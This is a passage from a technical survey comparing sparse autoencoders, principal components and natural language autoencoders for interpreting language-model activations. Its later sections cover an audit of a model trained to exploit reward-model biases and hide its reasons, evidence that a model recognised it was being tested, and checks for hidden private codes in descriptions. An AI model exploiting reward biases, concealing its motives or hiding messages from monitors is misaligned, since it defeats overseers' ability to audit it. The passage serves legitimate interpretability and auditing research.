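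In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large model, using activations from the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three dictionaries, the largest with 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. Many latents were abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge, though the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

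Abstract concepts are harder to test than Arabic letters, so Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each latent's description fitted the passages that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They chose the latents for this test because their meanings looked simple, and used a separate automated test to compare larger numbers of latents with neurons. To test causal effects, they fixed selected latents at chosen values, and the output of the model being studied changed in ways that fitted the descriptions. Shi and colleagues note that Templeton's team tuned the strength of these interventions by hand and reported selected successes. The results are therefore good evidence about those latents but weak evidence about the average one.

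Gao and colleagues then trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They tested whether single latents could detect known properties, and whether simple explanations could predict when a latent was active. They also switched latents off one at a time to see how widely the effects spread over the possible next tokens. The autoencoder's reconstructions lost much of the information that GPT-4 uses to predict the next token. When they replaced GPT-4's activations, its predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

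A convincing description of a latent does not show that the model uses the latent's direction, because the sentences at one extreme of almost any direction have something in common. In a 2021 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that scored highest along various directions in BERT, an older language model. People found a pattern in 80 per cent of cases for BERT's own coordinates, 82 per cent for random directions and 14 per cent for sentences picked at random.

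### Why latents do not count features

Researchers choose the number of latents before training. The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries came from the same activations, but the number of live latents grew with the width:

| Latents | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary are not a count of Sonnet's features, because the number depends on how dead latents are defined and how the autoencoder is trained. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it stayed at zero on a sample of 10 million tokens, so a latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would usually count as dead. Gao and colleagues took steps to prevent dead latents when they trained an autoencoder on GPT-4's activations, and only 7 per cent were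 dead, which left about 15 million live. We therefore can't use the two live counts to determine which model has more features.

Sharkey and colleagues hoped to use dead latents to find the right dictionary width. On their artificial data, latents began to die once they outnumbered the features. On a small language model with 256 dimensions, none died even in the largest dictionary, so the researchers suggested, very tentatively, that the model had over 100,000 features. In a later retrospective, they regretted giving a number because many people read too much into it, and they suspected that the autoencoders had needed more training.

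Latents may also be divisible. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 dictionary. With 2,304 latents, about four of them active per column, it explained 55 per cent of the columns' variance. Many latents therefore look like combinations of more basic parts, although this experiment didn't test whether GPT-2 itself uses those parts.

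### Splitting and absorption

Wider dictionaries often replace one latent with several narrower ones. Cunningham and colleagues saw a latent for apostrophes split into latents for apostrophes in particular contexts. Splitting could reveal finer detail in the model, but it also occurs when there is none to find.

Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues that used data from two round Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. The two clusters were the only features, yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents, over a wide range of penalty weights. This would be true even with unlimited data. In GPT-2, the same researchers found that information about which of two names comes first in a sentence was spread over at least ten latents. Each responded to a small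 set of prompts with no obvious common theme.

Absorption is harder to notice. In the earlier example with "animal" and "dog", a dictionary could lower its penalty by adding the "animal" direction to the "dog" column. Chanin and colleagues, also in Shi and colleagues' account, showed that a continuous path leads there from the correct dictionary. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "animal" and $w_2$ the direction for "dog", at right angles and of length 1. Move a share $\delta$ of the "animal" direction into the "dog" column, and let the encoder subtract the same share from the "animal" latent whenever a dog is present:

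$$w_1 + w_2 = (1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1).$$

The reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$. If we rescale the new column to length 1, the L1 penalty on a text about a dog is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. At that point the "animal" latent is silent on dogs. Every step along the way lowers the loss, so gradient descent has a reason to leave the correct dictionary.

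Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and found a latent that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short". A latent for that particular word was active instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to other letters, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The passages that activated the "S" latent fitted its description, so they gave no sign of the gap. Across many dictionaries, average rates of this failure, called absorption, reached about 35 per cent and rose with dictionary width. These rates come from one spelling task and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

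The "animal" and "dog" example has two features in two dimensions, so absorption doesn't require superposition. In both this example and the two-cluster one, we know exactly what the features are, so the failures come from the method. One remedy is the Matryoshka design, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, so that general latents can't stay inactive on inputs that specific latents cover. In a large comparison, it was the only design whose absorption did not get worse as the dictionary grew. However, the researcher imposes the nesting whether or not the model's features are organized that way.

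### Different dictionaries from different seeds

If an autoencoder finds the model's own features, a second run from different random weights should find them again. Results differ on how often this happens. Leask and colleagues compared two small GPT-2 dictionaries and found that 94 per cent of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. But Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

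Gerasimov and colleagues studied which latents reappear across training runs. In their experiments, which Shi and colleagues summarize, the reproducible latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text and had little effect individually, but as a group they occupied similar subspaces in different runs. This resembles the linear autoencoder, where training determines the subspace but not the axes within it. In such cases, a description of the subspace would apply to other runs, while a description of a single latent might not.

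Seed dependence could be a fault of the method, if the activations contain definite directions that training fails to settle on. It could also mean that the premise of single directions is wrong for this part of the activation. Comparing runs can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct is sometimes called dark matter. For a layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as a function of the number of latents $m$. Shi and colleagues give the fit as

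$$0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317}.$$

With 16,384 latents, about 31 per cent is unexplained. With a million, 22 per cent still is, and according to the formula no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6 per cent. That limit is unproven because it is extrapolated beyond the widths anyone measured.

A linear map from the activation could predict part of the reconstruction error, and its size even better, so the error is not just noise. Tokens that a small dictionary reconstructs badly tend to be hard for larger dictionaries to reconstruct too. The model also relies on the error. Marks and colleagues traced how latents in one layer affect those in later layers, keeping the errors as separate parts of the diagram. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed.

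Some of the reconstruction error comes from the method. An L1 penalty shrinks the latents, dead latents contribute nothing, and rare features may never get a latent. Some may also arise because the assumption that only a few features are active at once is wrong. If an activation contains a dense component, in which many things vary together, a sparse autoencoder would need many active latents to capture it, and the sparsity penalty may cause it to be left out. Engels and colleagues include such a component in their model of the error, but they have not isolated it in a real network.

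Explained variance is also a poor guide to what affects the model's output. Braun and colleagues found a direction with very high variance that had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 latents to represent this direction, while one they trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations used two.

### Curved features

No single direction can represent a feature that varies around a circle, like the days of the week. A sparse autoencoder can still reconstruct the circle by covering it with latents that each respond to a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. A few common curved features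 could use up latents this way, leaving fewer for rare features.

They worked this out in a simple model. Suppose each latent serves only one feature, and feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of inputs. If an autoencoder gives it $n_i$ latents, its loss whenever it is active is $L_i(n_i)$. The total loss is then

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i),$$

and training has to divide a fixed number of latents among the features. For ordinary features that are either on or off, one latent is enough. The best use of $m$ latents is to give one to each of the $m$ most common features, so a wider dictionary always finds more.

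For curved features, a second latent and a third also help. Suppose $p_i$ falls in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and $L_i$ in proportion to $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows only as

$$m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In a simulation where one very common feature was curved and the rest were ordinary, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

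Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real autoencoders behave this way, and some of their evidence suggests not. When the artificial feature varied in both strength and angle, as real features appear to, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. Tiling should also produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but they found few of these in a set of autoencoders for Gemma 2. However, according to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues found that known curved features in Llama 3.1 8B were spread over far more latents than the features had dimensions. Among the latents for years, some responded to particular decades and others to the last digit.

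Tiling violates the first premise, at least if the premise means that each feature has one direction. The autoencoder may reconstruct the curve well, and each latent may have a clear description, but a list of the latents would not show that together they form a circle.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues also asked how much of an autoencoder's success on real activations depends on learning the right directions. They trained ordinary autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions. In one, the decoder's columns stayed at their random starting values, and in another the encoder's weights did. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder's columns could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

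They compared the versions on several tests. For sparse probing, they picked the single latent that best separated texts with and without some property and trained a classifier on it alone. Guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, they tried to change one fact while leaving others alone, for instance by moving latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French. These are the scores for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with BatchTopK autoencoders and 160 active latents:

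| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An automated test measured how well descriptions predicted when a latent was active. The soft-frozen version scored about 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The scores may be this close partly because there are so many latents. Among 73,728 random directions, some will line up with any given property by chance.

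Full training still helped when Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with five frozen variants, across three layers and two designs. Of the 30 comparisons on each measure, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. In two of the three layers, all the causal editing scores were close to 0.5, so there was little difference to detect.

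The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting direction. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can bring a soft-frozen column much closer to a feature than chance would. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and it did clearly worse on causal editing.

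Other tests separate learned directions from random ones more clearly. Makelov and colleagues checked whether changing a few latents could reproduce a known change in GPT-2's behaviour on the task with two names. A frozen random decoder did much worse at this than a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations and not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

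A related control keeps the autoencoder but randomizes the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that common quality scores were broadly similar for trained transformers and ones with random weights. An untrained transformer's activations still carry information about its input words, so latents for particular words could look interpretable even though the network had learned nothing. Together with the chess results, where the gap between trained and random networks was large, this suggests that the usual scores partly measure structure in the text.

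### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even an imperfect dictionary could be useful. In AxBench (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in the activations of Gemma 2 models and of steering the models towards them. For detection, methods that learned from labelled examples did better than sparse autoencoders. One of these, the difference in means, simply subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. For steering, a judge model scored how well the output expressed the concept, followed the instructions and stayed fluent. Shi and colleagues give the combined scores on a scale from 0 to 2:

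| Steering method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a single direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.165 |

Part of the gap came from choosing the wrong latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose better ones, steering with sparse autoencoders performed almost as well as a common fine-tuning method, though still worse than prompting. Choosing latents this way makes the dictionary more useful but loses the advantage of needing no labels.

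Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder latents with ordinary logistic regression on the activations. They tested both with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Logistic regression did better on average in all four situations, although latents did better on some datasets. These results included scarce and unreliable labels, the conditions where sparse autoencoders might have been expected to help most. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results in March 2025 and announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

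Latents can also detect a concept well but control it poorly. In 2026, Cassano and colleagues studied methods that remove a concept from generated images by pushing its latents strongly downwards. Between 43 and 61 per cent of the resulting images had visible defects, compared with 1 or 2 per cent from the unmodified generators. One method's rate fell from 57 to 16 per cent when the latents were used only to find the affected parts of the image, which were then replaced.

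These comparisons start from a concept someone has already named, which is where labelled methods are strongest. A dictionary can also reveal properties nobody thought to look for. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize people's professions on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then read descriptions of the 67 latents that most affected the classifier on Pythia-70M and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the classifier's worst group rose from 24 to 76 per cent, while switching off random latents had no effect. On Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure raised it from 18 to only 50 per cent, and a classifier built from 20 hand-picked keywords reached 87.

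## Compressing activations: principal components and text

Sparse dictionaries leave part of every activation unexplained, and their latents can change from one training run to the next. If a short code could summarize activations well, there would be little reason to accept these problems. Researchers have tried using a set of principal components or a passage of English as the short code.

### Principal components as a dictionary

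We can treat the principal directions as a dictionary and ask what each one responds to. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al.) did this for the residual stream of a small model, Pythia-70M. Its automated interpretability score is the correlation between a direction's actual values and those a language model predicts from a description of the direction. With 150 directions of each kind, sparse autoencoder latents scored far higher than principal components in the early layers, but the gap almost disappeared in the final layer. Sparse autoencoders may work less well there. The test may also be weaker, because late features are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, which the describing model was not shown. Even in an early layer, the first five latents scored only between −0.11 and 0.57.

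Cunningham and colleagues also compared how precisely the two dictionaries could change the model's behaviour on sentences with two names. They replaced one name, for instance "Bob" with "Vanessa", and copied feature values from the altered sentence into the model's run on the original. They needed to copy fewer latents than principal components to bring the output equally close to that of the altered sentence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. But the sparser dictionaries could not fully reproduce the altered sentence's output, because they reconstruct activations imperfectly, while a full set of principal components can reconstruct them exactly.

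The full set of principal components is hard to read, however. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, includes a baseline of principal components fitted to 200 million activations. This baseline reconstructs every activation perfectly, but nearly all its components are nonzero for every token. Explaining one activation from Gemma 2 2B would mean reading about 2,300 numbers, compared with 160 for the sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the same model.

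A principal component sometimes identifies a single property better than a sparse latent does. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compared single latents with the tenth principal component of a model trained on neutrino events. It measured how often a random event of the right kind scored higher than a random event of another kind, so guessing would give 0.5. For clean events, the latent scored 0.911 and the component 0.846. For events dominated by auxiliary signals, the scores were about equal (0.840 and 0.847). For events with a high charge, the component was clearly better. Charge varies across all events, which may be why a sparse latent captured it poorly.

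### Where a few dimensions are enough

Principal components are a good choice for a curved quantity that we already know about, because we can select the tokens that express it. Suppose the activations for weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1, and one token in 1,000 names a weekday. Each of the circle's two directions has a variance of 0.5 on those tokens, but the circle adds only about 0.0005 to the variance in each direction over all tokens. Principal component analysis on ordinary text would therefore rank it far below more common patterns. Instead, we can average the activations for each weekday and find the principal components of the seven averages. If the days differ mainly in their place on the circle, two components recover it, with the days still in order.

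Principal components are also useful when a layer's outputs fill only part of the space. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that carries information between tokens. In the smallest GPT-2 model, each head computes 64 numbers, and a fixed linear map turns them into a vector of 768 numbers. Apart from a constant offset, all of a head's outputs therefore lie in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, so 64 principal components can reproduce them exactly.

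It can still be useful to unpack activations compressed this way, because the 64 dimensions may hold more than 64 features in superposition. Discarding the empty dimensions leaves all lengths and angles unchanged, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the 64 coordinates can reach the same loss with about a twelfth as many weights.

Discarding dimensions that are only nearly empty is riskier. A feature that has strength 1 on one token in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001, while one with the same strength on half of all tokens has a variance of 0.25. A cutoff based on variance would drop the rare feature first, even if it mattered a lot on the few tokens where it was active.

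### A code made of words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a passage of English as the code. The encoder, called the activation verbalizer, is a copy of the language model under study. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces a placeholder's vector, and it writes a description. The decoder, called the activation reconstructor, is another copy of the model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its internal state at the last token into a reconstruction of the activation.

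With $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)} \big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big].$$

It is the usual reconstruction error, averaged over activations $h$ (each scaled to length 1) and over the descriptions $z$ that the verbalizer might write.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbalizer can't. A numerical latent can move slightly in the direction that lowers the error, whereas a word can't become slightly different. A small change to the verbalizer's weights changes only how probable each word is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished description. The reward is $r(h,z) = -\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$, and its average changes with the weights $\phi$ as

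$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(h,z)\, \nabla_\phi \log V_\phi(z \mid h) \,\big].$$

The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the better ones more likely. If two descriptions lead to errors of 0.3 and 0.5, their rewards are −0.3 and −0.5, which average −0.4. Training raises the probability of the first description, whose reward is 0.1 above average, and lowers the probability of the second, whose reward is 0.1 below.

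An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets cut off at a random token and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated on three Claude models. The variance explained grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes many more steps than the last.

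These figures overlap with the 65 per cent or more that Templeton and colleagues reported for sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, but the models differ and the text method ignores the activation's length. Text also isn't an especially small code. A description can run to almost 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that allows up to

$$500 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 8{,}300$$

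bits, about 15 times as many as the TopK code with 32 active latents in the earlier example. Fluent English uses only part of this capacity, because each word is partly predictable from the words before it.

### Why the descriptions are readable

Unlike the latents of a sparse autoencoder, words have meanings before training starts. Both halves of a natural language autoencoder start from a model already trained on English, and the warm start trains them to use ordinary summaries. If an activation comes from a text about Korean history, the easiest way for the verbalizer to convey that is to write that the text is about Korean history.

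The loss does not require words to keep these meanings. If the verbalizer swapped "cat" and "dog" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would stay the same, just as when we mix the latents of a linear autoencoder and undo the mixing in the decoder. The loss also does not require real sentences. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up.

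Readability depends on the warm start and on a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the verbalizer's word probabilities and those the warm-started verbalizer would give for the same activation. This penalizes changes in the verbalizer's language, whereas the KL term in a variational autoencoder penalizes the amount of information in the code.

The two halves could still have developed a private code within normal-looking English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an unrelated model rewrite the descriptions from a publicly released autoencoder. Rewriting worsened the reconstruction by only 2.1 per cent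 of the gap between the original description and a description of another activation. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* attributes these results to the penalty and says that training without it could turn out differently. It also argues that the descriptions' voice comes from the way Claude Opus 4.5 portrays a thinking model. At least their layout of short paragraphs with bold headings comes from the summaries, and it persists through training.

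Reinforcement learning can remove some of what the verbalizer learns during the warm start. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a blog post about experiments on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, describes adding to every summary a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, then dropped it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A sentence repeated for every activation carries no information about any of them and takes up space in a description of limited length.

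### Editing a description to steer the model

A good reconstruction does not show that the model uses what the description mentions. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The test then had three steps:

1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
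2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two outputs.
3. They added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

At a high enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. About half the attempts succeeded, and some of the others produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation's direction outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, where earlier research had shown which layer holds the plan.

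The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the added vector may just have made that word more likely. A second test avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd numbers much more common. The result is fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

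Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these tests show a causal link but question the claim that the description reveals a belief. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model might react as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. Steering could have the same effect whether it acted on a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

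### The auditing test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions help an investigator. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained on documents about a fictional study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit most of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its reasons. An AI agent had to find out why the target behaved strangely.

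According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with natural language autoencoders succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the target's training data. Agents without them succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same kind of general text revealed individual habits, such as the preference for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

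The advantage depended on the setup. Agents that could search the documents used in the first stage of training often found the fictional study almost at once, and the descriptions gave them no added benefit. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea connecting them. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information about the fictional study. An auditor would normally start with such a copy, but this makes it harder to tell how much of a description comes from the activation and how much from the verbalizer's weights.

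In a real audit of an early version of Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed investigators to a cause they could check. The model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as though the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the investigators to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

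### Invented details

Descriptions often combine a correct theme with false specifics. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 per cent of claims about themes fit the text, compared with 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Repetition was a more useful sign, since claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

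False details can remain in the descriptions because they help the reconstruction. A description that names the wrong Korean king still moves the reconstruction towards Korean kings. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a blog post about an autoencoder for Qwen 3.6-27B, reports that about 90 per cent of the specific names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions had no support in the text. Yet replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered the variance explained by 0.219, while rewriting the general topics and style lowered it by 0.072.

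*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more extreme test, in which Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the warm start. A judge model then checked the trained verbalizer's claims against the text:

| Warm start | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained at the end | Claims that fit the text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
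| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstruct almost equally well, though one makes about ten times as many true claims. Even with normal summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning. The false summaries may have allowed good reconstruction because they still quoted the last words of the text correctly, and a description of the last token alone is nearly enough to reconstruct the activation. An autoencoder trained to write only that description explained 0.67 of the variance. The test used a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's usual training documents, so its accuracy figures do not apply to Opus 4.6, but it shows that variance explained does not measure whether a description is true.

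### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction requires a description to identify an activation, not to explain it. Suppose the description is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the second could be false or missing with little effect on the reconstruction score.

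Denamganaï measured a similar gap, using the reconstructor to judge which of several descriptions fitted an activation best. The verbalizer's own description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions of itself with one false claim about the conversation only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing, given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. Training never requires a description to rule out a similar but false one, and Denamganaï suggests adding such comparisons to the training objective.

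Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had acknowledged most of this. They recommend reading descriptions for themes, treating them as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that other methods are hardest to find in the cases where auditors most need them, such as hidden goals. For example, Anthropic reports that 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark produced descriptions suggesting that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The rate changed as expected when researchers steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. But it would have changed in the same way if the descriptions reflected a state that only tracks whether prompts look artificial.

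More recent work has improved the method without closing this gap. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B either a text or descriptions of its own activations on that text. The model guessed the writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book, more accurately from the descriptions than from the text under almost every wording of the question. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model could not report when asked directly. Rewarding true claims for the last 50 training steps made the descriptions substantially more accurate but somewhat less sensitive to concepts added by steering. Rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague and evasive.

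Bazzani and Mossing also found that some abilities got worse with longer training, even as reconstruction improved. Descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had solved without writing out its reasoning. The verbalizer may have replaced this information with details more useful for reconstruction but less useful to an auditor.

### What each code provides

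| | Principal components | Sparse dictionary | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for one activation | A position in a subspace | A few active latents and their strengths | A short passage |
| What stays the same across activations | The subspace | The directions | The language |
| Meaning of the parts | Often none for a single axis | Worked out after training | Mostly fixed before training |
| Typical failure | Loses rare features and mixes common ones | Splits, absorbs or misses features | Makes fluent false claims |

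A sparse dictionary is best suited to measuring the same thing many times. A latent's strength is a number that can be compared across millions of tokens with little computation. Two text descriptions of the same state may use different words, and generating each one takes hundreds of tokens, so describing the activations at every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A latent's label is also text and can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found incorrect automatic labels even among the latents that best separated examples in its tests.

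Text can express relations that a list of latents leaves out. If the latents for "Russian", "user" and "language" are active, we still can't tell whether the user speaks Russian, is learning it or has asked about it. A sentence can specify which, and an auditor can then look for evidence for or against it. Because the reconstructor is a large neural network, it can also turn that sentence into a vector that no fixed dictionary contains.

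The success of text descriptions shows that a code can be readable without being wide, if its symbols already have meanings and training preserves them. It doesn't show that an activation has only a few underlying parts, because each description picks a few hundred words from a vocabulary of many thousands, much as a sparse code picks a few features from a large set.

The two approaches can also be combined. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a verbalizer the direction of a single sparse autoencoder latent instead of a whole activation. The verbalizer sometimes wrote a reasonable label, although it had not been trained to do this. When the reconstructor was given a latent's label, it almost always failed to produce a vector close to the latent's direction. Lin and Chanin call the experiment unscientific and do not know why the labelling sometimes works.
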